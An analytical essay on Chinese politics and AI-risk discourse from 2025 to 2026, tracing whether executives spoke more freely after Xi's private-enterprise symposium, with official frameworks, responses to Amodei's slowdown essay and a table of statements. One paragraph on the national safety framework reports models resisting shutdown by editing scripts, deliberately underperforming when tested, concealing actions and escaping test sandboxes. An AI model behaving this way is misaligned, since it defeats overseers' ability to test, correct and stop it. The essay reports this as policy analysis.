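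On the afternoon of the symposium, the leaders of the national legislature put the draft Private Economy Promotion Law on the agenda for the following week. The legislature's Standing Committee passed it on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. It is China's first basic law devoted to the private sector. At the government's press conference on the law, Vice Minister of Justice Wang Zhenjiang said private firms still had trouble competing fairly, getting finance and defending their rights, partly because officials had not carried out existing policies. The law was meant to turn those policies into binding rules, and he did not link it to free expression.

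The law gives private companies equal legal status with other kinds of business. It states that promoting the private economy must follow the Party's leadership and keep to the "correct political direction", and it requires company owners and managers to support that leadership. The chapter on rights protects the reputations of private companies and the people who run them. It forbids anyone to insult or defame them maliciously online, and requires platforms to deal with such posts and report them to the authorities.

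The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, worked towards the same end with a 2025 campaign against what it called "black mouths", accounts that spread false stories about companies or demand money to keep quiet about them.

All three measures protect companies from other citizens, including bloggers, customers, competitors and sometimes journalists. Some of this is defamation law of the kind most countries have, and extortion by online accounts is a real nuisance to Chinese firms. But executives' latitude to speak depends on limiting what a regulator may do when it dislikes their public remarks, and none of the measures does that. The court cases would not have helped Ma in 2020, because nobody had defamed him.

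The effect on the debate about AI may even run slightly the other way. Someone outside the industry who accuses a Chinese AI company of releasing a dangerous model now has more reason to worry about a complaint or a lawsuit, especially if some of the facts are wrong. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, so this is only a possibility. An executive who wants to say the same about his own company's models is in the same position as before.

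### Had the crackdown really ended?

Many observers thought so. You Chuanman, a law lecturer at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, told Bloomberg that the meeting was the strongest signal China could send to restore confidence, because Xi attended in person. Bishop also thought Ma had clearly been rehabilitated. Posts about the symposium on the social media site Weibo had more than 70 million views by nine that evening, and nearly all the comments were favourable, but Weibo is heavily censored, so they are a poor guide to public opinion.

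There is good evidence that the campaign against technology firms was over, but it had probably ended before the symposium. In July 2023, the month regulators closed the Ant case with a fine, the State Council issued 31 measures to support private business. That December, legislators put the promotion law on their schedule. After the symposium, in March 2025, *Qiushi* carried another article by Xi, and China Daily (2025) reported that it repeated his support for both the state and private sectors. The symposium therefore looks more like a confirmation at the highest level than a change of course. This is close to the view of You, who called it an "enabling policy" and denied that it was a 180-degree shift.

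Even after ending a campaign, the state can start another. Few China watchers expected a return to the looser days before 2020, according to Bloomberg. Commentators on the symposium mostly passed over a precedent. On 21 July 2020 Xi met business leaders from private, state-owned and foreign firms and urged officials to protect companies through the pandemic. Geopolitechs recounts that he presented this as preserving the country's productive forces. That encouragement did not protect Ma when he criticised regulators three months later.

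If DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai goes through, that will be decent evidence that the relationship has changed. The reported limits on foreign travel by its staff are evidence against this. They are a different kind of control from the fines and investigations of 2021, and in some ways more personal.

### Weak growth and American pressure

A more sceptical view is that Xi was being pleasant to private business because he needed something from it. The observers Wenxuecity quotes thought he wanted to revive a weak economy by restoring entrepreneurs' confidence, but doubted that confidence would fully return while the policies of the crackdown years remained in place. Donald Trump had just returned to the White House, and Beijing was preparing for a trade war.

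American pressure may explain why Xi held the meeting in February 2025, and in person. The emphasis of his speech fits that explanation, since he spent much of it assuring his listeners that their difficulties were temporary and local. Private investment outside property had grown by 6% in 2024, according to Yicai, but the profits of private industrial firms had risen by only 0.5%. American pressure doesn't explain the 2023 measures or the decision to draft the law, which came long before Trump's return.

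The obvious test is whether the leadership turns cold once growth recovers, as it did between 2018 and 2020 when its worries changed, but that test hasn't come yet. Xinhua's *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026) describes another meeting, which Li Qiang held with economists and entrepreneurs on 13 July 2026. The participants called the economy generally stable, but Li still asked for stronger measures to support demand, help for companies and quick answers to their concerns. While the premier is still asking for such things, both a cynic and an optimist would expect friendliness towards entrepreneurs, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

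The publication of the speech does give the sceptics some support. By the time *Qiushi* printed it in August 2025, Beijing had become worried about "involution", its word for competition in which companies cut prices until nobody makes money. China Policy's *Xi's sustained support for private economy's 'high-quality development'* therefore reads the article as an instruction to private firms to give up price wars and follow the national strategy. In February, most people had heard the same speech as a reassurance. Its meaning as a political signal had changed with the leadership's concerns.

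### Private firms in the service of national technology

The guest list and later events best support the view that Xi was recruiting the entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) described the guests as executives whose companies Xi hopes will reduce China's reliance on American technology. RIETI took a similar view, noting that five of the six speakers came from "hard tech", meaning physical products and basic technology rather than shopping apps. Zhang Jun, chief economist at the brokerage China Galaxy Securities, told Yicai that technology founders made up a larger share of the guests than in 2018. Teng Tai, director of the Wanbo New Economic Research Institute, saw a plan to use private firms to lead innovation and raise consumer demand.

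Both economists were speaking to Chinese state-owned media the day after the event and had little reason to be critical, but analysts in Japan and the United States said nearly the same thing. So did one of the guests, Xu Ming, founder of the satellite company GalaxySpace. He told Yicai that he had left more confident and more determined to pursue "technological innovation and self-reliance", a phrase that resembles the wording of official documents.

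Xi does not seem to have held another meeting with technology founders on the scale of the 2025 symposium. The closest was his visit to a Beijing technology park on 9 February 2026, when he talked with researchers and company heads. Lei Jun was there again. The visit's theme is in the title of Xinhua's official report, *Xi stresses sci-tech self-reliance in building modern socialist country* (2026). China Policy's *Xi signals shift in PRC's innovation approach* explains that officials treat Xi's first inspection trip of each year as a guide to his priorities, and that this one mattered more than usual because it opened a new five-year plan. That July he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person. Sylvia Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took this as a sign that AI had become part of China's geopolitical strategy.

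DeepSeek's new state investors and its work with Huawei also fit this reading. The travel limits fit it best, because a government would have reason to keep private firms' researchers at home if it regarded the firms as strategic assets, but not if it had simply decided to leave them alone.

A weakness of this reading is that it can fit almost any evidence. The guests included makers of pork and infant formula and the head of a food-delivery company. RIETI attributes the food producers' presence to national security, but one could probably find a national goal for any large business. Chinese leaders have also spent decades asking entrepreneurs to serve the country. The reading is useful mainly because it predicted better than the other two where the state's money and attention would go over the next two years.

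The readings also have different consequences for an executive who worries about AI. If the crackdown had simply ended, he could expect more latitude on every subject, including AI. If Xi was offering latitude to revive growth, he might withdraw it once growth returned. But if Xi was recruiting companies for a technological contest with the United States, the safety of warning about AI would depend mainly on whether the leadership thought the warning helped or hindered that contest. An executive could judge that only from what the leadership itself was saying about AI's dangers.

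## What was Beijing itself saying about AI risk?

Chinese leaders were talking about keeping AI under human control well before the symposium. In October 2023, three months before Li Qiang's red-line remark at Davos, Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative that asked countries to make AI steadily safer and more controllable. In February 2025, the month of the symposium, leading Chinese AI experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) took the launch as evidence that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. The published version of Xi's speech on 17 February did not mention AI's dangers, so if executives later became more open about them, they may have been following these other official statements.

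### Caution and rapid adoption in 2025

Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He told the members that AI brings unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges, and that China must keep the initiative in both developing and governing it. Zhang Xin's newspaper commentary on the session, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, lists technology getting out of control among those risks, along with biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs.

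At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Li Qiang said that countries needed more agreement on how to balance development with security. He proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, which was founded in Shanghai a year later.

On 15 September the standards committee TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI's risks and how to handle them. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. They report that the new version adds material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, open-source models and the labour market, along with a scheme for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that it gives developers practical advice, such as keeping a way to restore an earlier version of a model.

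Meanwhile, the government was trying to spread AI through the whole economy. After the rush to install R1, the State Council launched its national AI Plus programme in August 2025. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, lists its six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its proposals range from "intelligent teachers" to law enforcement. By June 2026, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products, and the country's models were processing over 140 trillion tokens a day.

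According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. But the think tank ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same issue covers China's official white paper on arms control, which mentioned combining AI with dual-use chemicals but not AI's other possible uses in weapons of mass destruction or its use in cyberattacks.

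In late 2025, an executive could have cited a national framework to justify mentioning loss of control. But the stronger political signal was to adopt AI, and a warning that made hospitals or factories hesitate would have worked against a State Council programme.

### Firmer language in the summer of 2026

Official language on controlling AI became firmer in 2026, and Xi used it himself before an international audience. In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, which Xinhua published in English as Xi's *Full text* (2026), he asked how people should get along with thinking machines. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. He named no country,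 but Washington's chip controls are the obvious target.

Two days later Xinhua said in a commentary that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling it. Xi had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and the commentary repeated the comparison several times. Local officials who had spent a year promoting AI Plus could therefore keep promoting it.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, gave state television a list of five AI security challenges, which TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reproduces. One was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning older approaches to security and that a risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging. Another was "technological hegemony", the usual official phrase for American dominance. Nearly all the official statements that followed also put these two concerns together.

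### The answer to Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Amodei accepted that slowing the most advanced work worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, so he asked the US government not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

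China's foreign ministry responded on the Monday, when its spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a reply to the executives' call for a slowdown. But according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the question put to Guo concerned Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. If so, Guo may have been condemning fear of China at least as much as fear of AI. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Most people will have seen the remark without the question, though, and a cautious executive would probably have read it as criticism of fear about AI in general.

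The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, although Amodei was a private citizen writing on his own account. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how the state-run Global Times then gathered Chinese researchers to make the same case. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to hold China back. Discussing Anthropic, Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". By then, the term fitted DeepSeek just as well.

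Later that week the Global Times argued at greater length that the American executives had commercial motives. Amodei's essay appeared the day after the press revealed Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Anthropic had also signed large contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon for more than $100 billion. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that compulsory safety tests and outside audits would burden newcomers more than the established leaders, who can afford them.

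The point about newcomers is serious, and the former White House AI official David Sacks made a similar accusation in the United States. But a company can profit from a true warning. The paper's other main charge, that the Americans were not slowing down themselves, now looks weaker. By early December both Amodei and Altman had written that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

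Beijing would have found a slowdown hard to accept even without the chip controls, because China was behind and a pause would have kept it there. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China would not endanger a "core sovereignty capability" after working for years to narrow the gap. Amodei's proposal included the controls, so he was asking China to slow down with the Americans and then stay behind them.

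### The security minister's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, and before Guo's remark, an essay by Chen Yixin began to circulate in the Chinese press. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. He wrote the essay for the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, and Caixin republished it that evening. Such articles take a long time to prepare, so he had probably finished it before Amodei's was published.

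Chen named six areas of risk, which the finance site JRJ set out in Chinese:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up conflict.
- **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find weaknesses in software and exploit them.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign products.
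- **Monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, blacklists and closed models to keep others from advancing.
- **Social order.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can deepen prejudice, and the law lags behind.
- **War.** AI helps armies to pick and strike targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six involves AI escaping human control, and in most of them the danger comes from foreigners. That focus is expected from a minister whose job is to catch spies, but it also shows that a Chinese official can warn extensively about AI without coming close to Amodei's main fear. Chen's remedies were equally conventional. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, new laws, and more research into China's own chips and software. Cowhig's translation of the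 essay's opening describes innovation as the "primary driving force" of policy and security as its baseline.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both Chen's warnings and Beijing's rejection of a slowdown. These were less contradictory than they may have looked, because if most of the danger comes from foreign governments with better AI, developing one's own AI faster is a way to become safer.

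### Self-improving AI in the national framework

On the evening of 14 September, a few hours after Guo's remark, the authorities announced the third version of the national framework. TC260 had drafted it with research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework can't have been a reaction to Amodei either, because a bilingual document that long takes more than two days to write. But parts of it are close to his concerns.

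One of Amodei's fears was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has already shown signs of improving itself in this way, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) gives the key phrase in English as a "self-accelerating trend". The framework's general principles include working towards international guidelines for catastrophic risks from AI.

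One passage cites industry reports of models misbehaving. Some altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems to get a better score. The passage concludes that such behaviour could make safety tests unreliable and allow systems to evade human intervention. It names no company, Chinese or foreign.

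The framework also discusses open-weight models, the kind DeepSeek releases. It notes that users may remove or weaken these models' safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders cannot inspect safeguards that the maker designs alone. It counts American export controls as a safety risk, on the grounds that a country could lose access to chips and software.

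All this is subject to an instruction to treat AI's innovative development as the first priority. The framework is guidance, not law, and its drafters want to give new products room for mistakes under supervision. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies carry the main responsibility and must consider safety from a product's design until its withdrawal. The framework relies on companies' own tests, outside checks and official spot checks.

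Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. They do largely agree on the dangers, but they disagree on the remedy and on who gets to propose it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable, a view that favors supervision over a pause. It is less clear that they are ready to govern it. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted by The News International, thought neither Beijing nor Washington looked prepared for a real loss of control.

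### A dialogue with Washington

Xi met Donald Trump in Washington later in September. Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "hoax" that month, so expectations were low. But after the summit, the two sides announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents.

It is unclear whether either has started work. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi and Trump did meet there on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. A channel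 for reporting incidents would be valuable if an AI system escaped human control, but the evidence so far consists mostly of announcements.

Four days before Trump's remark, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who had analysed the earlier framework, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The text does not call for a slowdown. But *Qiushi* also printed Xi's speech to the entrepreneurs, so the warning could give strong political cover to an executive who wanted to talk about the risk to human survival.

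The standard line remained in place, however. On 1 December an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, again quoted Xi's July words about staying alert to risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. It called security and control a precondition for high-quality development.

### What the advisers said in Hong Kong

In early December, several senior advisers discussed these questions publicly at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. They were scientists and policy experts, not company heads, so their remarks are better evidence of what people close to the state considered acceptable than of what executives dared to say. Kanchwala's account, which also relies on the South China Morning Post, covers three of them.

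Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back the whole field over any single worry. He wanted them to restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted mandatory incident reporting, and suggested China and the United States could make their notification mechanism work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident.

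Xue Lan of Tsinghua University moderated the session, much of which was about recursive self-improvement. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. Xue warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

His warning is a problem for Gao's proposal, because if developers can't tell beforehand which systems will exceed their design, regulators can't restrict only those systems. They might have to limit how fast everyone proceeds, which comes close to the "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement that Amodei had proposed in a second essay. Nobody on the panel seems to have drawn this conclusion. But the discussion shows that well-connected people could openly debate the most alarming form of AI progress three months after the foreign ministry had complained of fear-mongering, provided they also rejected the American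 call to slow down.

### Safe and costly warnings

By December 2026, an executive could safely discuss many aspects of AI risk. Misuse was the safest subject, because the security minister had already covered deepfakes, hacking and leaks. Controllability was nearly as safe, since Xi had spoken of human control in Shanghai. No official would mind an executive calling for laws, safety tests, incident reporting or talks between governments, because doing so means accepting that the state should lead. Even self-improving AI and threats to human survival had appeared in official publications.

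Endorsing a pause proposed by American companies would have been harder. The commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay a bid for hegemony, and state media had treated it as an attack on China. An executive who publicly agreed with him would have been siding with a man who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of chips. It would have been harder still for Liang, because Amodei wanted to tighten the controls that DeepSeek and Huawei were working to get around. This difficulty is an inference, since none of the texts contains a threat to penalize anyone for agreeing with Amodei.

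An executive who describes dangerous behaviour in his own company's models is a less certain case that falls between these. The official texts made it much safer to say that AI could escape human control than to say that one's own AI had tried to. The third framework gives him some protection because it discusses such behaviour at length, but it also makes companies responsible for preventing it, so a frank account might lead to an inspection.

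Comparing dates can help show whether the symposium or these texts better explain what executives did. If the symposium gave executives more latitude, warnings about AI should have become more frequent in the spring of 2025, and some should have gone beyond the official vocabulary. If executives were following the official texts, most of the change should have come later, especially from the summer of 2026, and their warnings should sound much like Xi's speech and the framework.

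## Did executives speak more freely about AI risk after the symposium?

If the symposium gave executives more freedom to warn about AI, their public warnings should have become more frequent or bolder after 17 February 2025. The change should have been larger at companies whose leaders met Xi than at companies whose leaders were absent, and its timing should fit the symposium better than any other date.

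DeepSeek released R1 four weeks before the symposium, and its influence is also almost impossible to rule out. A founder who spoke up that spring could have been encouraged by either event. Comparing guests with absentees helps a little, because everyone saw DeepSeek succeed but only some people attended the symposium. But the comparison is limited because absentees could read the same Xinhua summary and draw the same conclusions.

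Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and Unitree each had a founder or chief at the symposium, but Baidu did not. Nobody seems to have identified anyone from Zhipu, or from the younger model developers MiniMax and Moonshot, in the pictures either, so they count as absent here, though with slightly less certainty.

The table groups statements about AI risk by whether they concern jobs and society, misuse, compliance with content rules, or loss of control and catastrophe. Most of what Chinese executives say about AI fits none of these categories, so the table also includes "ambition", for visions of what AI will achieve, and "weakness", for admissions that China is behind.

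| Date | Speaker | Venue | Subject | Company at the symposium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Scientists' dialogue, Beijing | Loss of control and catastrophe | No |
| May 2024 | Zhang Peng, Zhipu | AI summit, Seoul | Loss of control and catastrophe | No |
| September 2024 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | Scientists' dialogue, Venice | Loss of control and catastrophe | No |
| September 2024 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou | Ambition | Yes |
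| December 2024 | Jack Ma, Alibaba | Ant Group event | Ambition | Yes |
| December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu | AI Safety Commitments | Several, including loss of control | Some |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou | Ambition | Yes |
| November 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Ambition | Yes |
| January 2026 | Justin Lin, Alibaba | AGI Next summit, Beijing | Weakness | Yes |
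| January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | AGI Next summit, Beijing | Weakness | No |
| September 2026 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou | Ambition | Yes |
| October 2026 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Wave by Vento, Italy | Ambition | Yes |

Every statement about danger in the table dates from before the symposium, but the venues differ too much to conclude that executives became more timid afterwards. In 2024 Zhang Peng and Tang Jie signed texts at meetings about AI safety, whereas most of the later remarks come from business conferences. The fairest comparison is between Alibaba's annual Apsara conferences, where the same man spoke to much the same audience before and after the symposium.

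The table also has no dated remarks by Pony Ma, Ren Zhengfei, Lei Jun or Wang Xingxing, who all attended, or by the heads of Baidu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Among the guests, the comparison therefore effectively covers only Alibaba. This is a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that the others kept silent.

*Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a July 2026 visit, counts it as a real failure that the Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledges, including Zhipu, never published the risk frameworks they had promised. If the symposium had made companies more willing to discuss catastrophic risk, the frameworks would have been an easy place to start, since the promise to publish them was already public.

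### Eddie Wu's superintelligence speech

On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told developers in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning, with artificial superintelligence (ASI) to follow. He used ASI to mean AI that surpasses humans and can improve itself. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates the whole speech, so readers can check what he left out.

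Wu described the path to ASI in three stages. AI first learned from people by absorbing nearly everything they had written. It is now starting to act for them by using software tools and writing code. In the last stage, it will learn directly from the physical world and no longer depend on human summaries of it. For example, a car company today plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. Wu thought an AI with access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. Models would also learn to build their own training infrastructure and upgrade their own architecture, and each interaction with the world would adjust them slightly.

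Wu expected this to bring advances such as new medicines, sustainable energy and interstellar travel. He said there might one day be more AI agents and robots than people, and that AGI would free humans from 80% of routine work. He presented this purely as a chance to create and explore, though many people would call it a threat to jobs.

The speech does not mention misuse, safety testing or loss of control. Wu came closest to discussing risk when he asked how humans would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and moved on to programmers who can give an instruction and have a working system built overnight.

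This omission is striking because self-improvement is the part of Wu's vision that worries safety researchers most. When Xi asked almost the same question in Shanghai ten months later, he answered it with laws, monitoring and emergency response. Wu also had official precedent for mentioning control, since TC260 had published the second version of its safety framework nine days before he spoke.

Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, called Wu's speech the first serious advocacy of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. Wu, one of Alibaba's 18 founders, was an unlikely advocate because he was known as reserved and rarely spoke in public. Afra traces the earlier reticence to the crackdown. After Ma's Bund speech, Alibaba and other large companies stopped presenting grand visions and stressed compliance and stability, and many founders feared saying the wrong thing. Afra says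 the mood changed with DeepSeek and doesn't mention the symposium.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, who introduced the essay, thought that Wu seemed sincere but that financial incentives probably better explained his remarks. Alibaba's shares had jumped because of its cloud growth and its plan to spend about $50 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. Investors around the world were rewarding companies for AI ambition, which gave Alibaba a strong reason to express it.

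Wu had also spoken boldly about AI before the symposium. KrASIA's *AI's future is only beginning, says Alibaba's Eddie Wu* describes his speech at the same conference in September 2024, five months before the symposium. In it, he predicted that AI's greatest effect would go well beyond better digital tools and a new generation of apps. His ambitions grew considerably between that speech and the later one.

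Still, Wu went beyond the official vocabulary, which is some evidence of greater latitude. The State Council had launched AI Plus a month earlier, and Matt Sheehan, whom Afra cites, notes that the policy document does not present AGI as the driver of change and pays little attention to the most advanced AI. Wu set out his stages again on 7 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. He is unlikely to have done so at a state-backed event if the first speech had got him into trouble.

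By late 2025, the head of a large Chinese company could safely promise to build a machine more intelligent than any human. The symposium may have contributed, since Xi had asked entrepreneurs for technological ambition. But such a promise also helped both the company's share price and the state's plans more than a warning about AI risk would have.

### Jack Ma's return, mostly in photographs

The symposium can't explain why Jack Ma began talking about AI again, because he started in December 2024, two months before it. He also said very little at his publicised appearances in 2026. His case would otherwise be the best test of the symposium's effect, because he had been punished for speaking and then sat in the front row.

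In June, Jack Ma planted rice outside Hangzhou with Alibaba's senior managers. *Hard work and endurance* (Shen, 2026) described the outing as a symbolic retreat that signalled resilience while Alibaba increased its commitment to AI. *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (DIGITIMES, 2026) lists the people photographed with him, including Wu, as well as Alibaba's chief scientist and Ant's chairman.

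In August Ma spent more than HK$600 million (about $76.5 million) on Alibaba shares. An unnamed source said he wanted to show confidence in the company's AI prospects, according to Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Invests USD76 Million to Raise Stake in Alibaba, Source Says* (2026). On 26 November he visited T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, where he talked with young engineers and gave a thumbs-up for the camera. National Business Daily's *"平头哥"关键时刻，马云现身* (2026) includes the photo, which Alibaba supplied, but does not quote him.

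The T-Head visit was well timed. A week earlier, Wu had told analysts that the unit's next chip, the V900, would go into mass production in early 2027, and Alibaba was already training its next generation of models on T-Head's chips. Beijing likes to see a famous founder encourage Chinese chip designers. Ma has presumably said more to employees than reporters have quoted. But in these appearances he was never as blunt as when he criticized regulators' work to a hall full of them, and he didn't discuss AI's dangers.

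Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, talks more. Yicai's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信最新发声* (2026) reports his remarks at an investment conference in Italy that autumn, less than a month after the American calls for a slowdown. Tsai predicted that within five years people would stop discussing AI as a separate subject, because it would be built into every business, as the internet is. He estimated the potential market for making knowledge workers more productive at about $50 trillion. He also compared open-source AI to a top university that admits students from around the world and offers them scholarships.

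Yicai's account doesn't mention risk or the slowdown. Open source was a safe topic, as Xi had called it a "historic opportunity" at the Shanghai conference in July, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). But Alibaba was committed to open source before Xi's remark, and had already released more than 300 open models by the time of Wu's speech in 2025.

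### Candour about falling behind

Chinese AI leaders have spoken frankly about one awkward subject, their lag behind the United States. At the AGI Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening despite the success of recent Chinese open-source models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that they cited American chip controls and a shortage of computing power. The Americans had ten to a hundred times as much infrastructure.

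Someone from Tencent was similarly gloomy, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). This was bolder than it may sound, because two Chinese AI companies had gone public the week before and investors were excited about the sector.

These remarks count against the idea that Chinese AI leaders only recite good news. But they don't show much about the symposium's effect, because people from Alibaba and Tencent, which were represented there, were about as frank as people from Zhipu, which apparently was not. The complaint also suits Beijing, since it puts the blame on American export controls and implies that China needs more chips of its own, as Xi had been telling entrepreneurs. Admitting that one's models are too weak is quite different from admitting that they might be dangerous, and in some ways it is the opposite.

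In November 2025, founders and researchers from Hangzhou's best-known young technology companies spoke on a panel, and the one who expressed concern about AI's impact was a DeepSeek researcher, judging by the title of Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage*. The founder of a brain–computer interface company instead described the difficulty of turning brain signals into the movements of a bionic hand, and Feng Ji discussed why Chinese players liked *Black Myth: Wukong*.

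### Who answered Amodei?

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 gave Chinese executives an obvious opportunity to talk about catastrophic risk. Musk and Altman replied within hours. A Chinese executive could have agreed that AI was advancing too fast, called the fear exaggerated, or accepted the danger but opposed the chip controls.

One web search and four news searches, two of the five in English and three in Chinese, turned up no such reply from any company leader. The searches targeted Zhipu and Tang Jie, Moonshot, and Zhou Hongyi, the outspoken founder of the security company 360. They did not cover Baidu, MiniMax, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi or Unitree by name, and they could easily have missed a sentence in a long interview or a WeChat post.

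State media coverage suggests the same. The long Global Times article of 18 September took its criticism of Amodei from Chinese researchers at think tanks and universities. Two days earlier, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) had relied on similar experts, who argued that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China. If the heads of China's AI companies had been willing to say this publicly, the paper would surely have wanted to quote them.

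The pattern continued in December. In Kanchwala's headline, "Chinese leaders" reject the slowdown, but *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) more accurately describes the speakers at the Hong Kong forum as senior advisers. Faisal adds that Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore were two of the forum's hosts.

Alibaba came closest to an answer on 22 September, when Wu spoke at the 2026 Apsara Conference and unveiled what Alibaba called China's most powerful AI chip. He said that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). Wu may mainly have been forecasting demand for computing power, because Yicai's Chinese headline refers to the total amount of thinking that machines will do, while the English one suggests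 a claim about how clever they will be.

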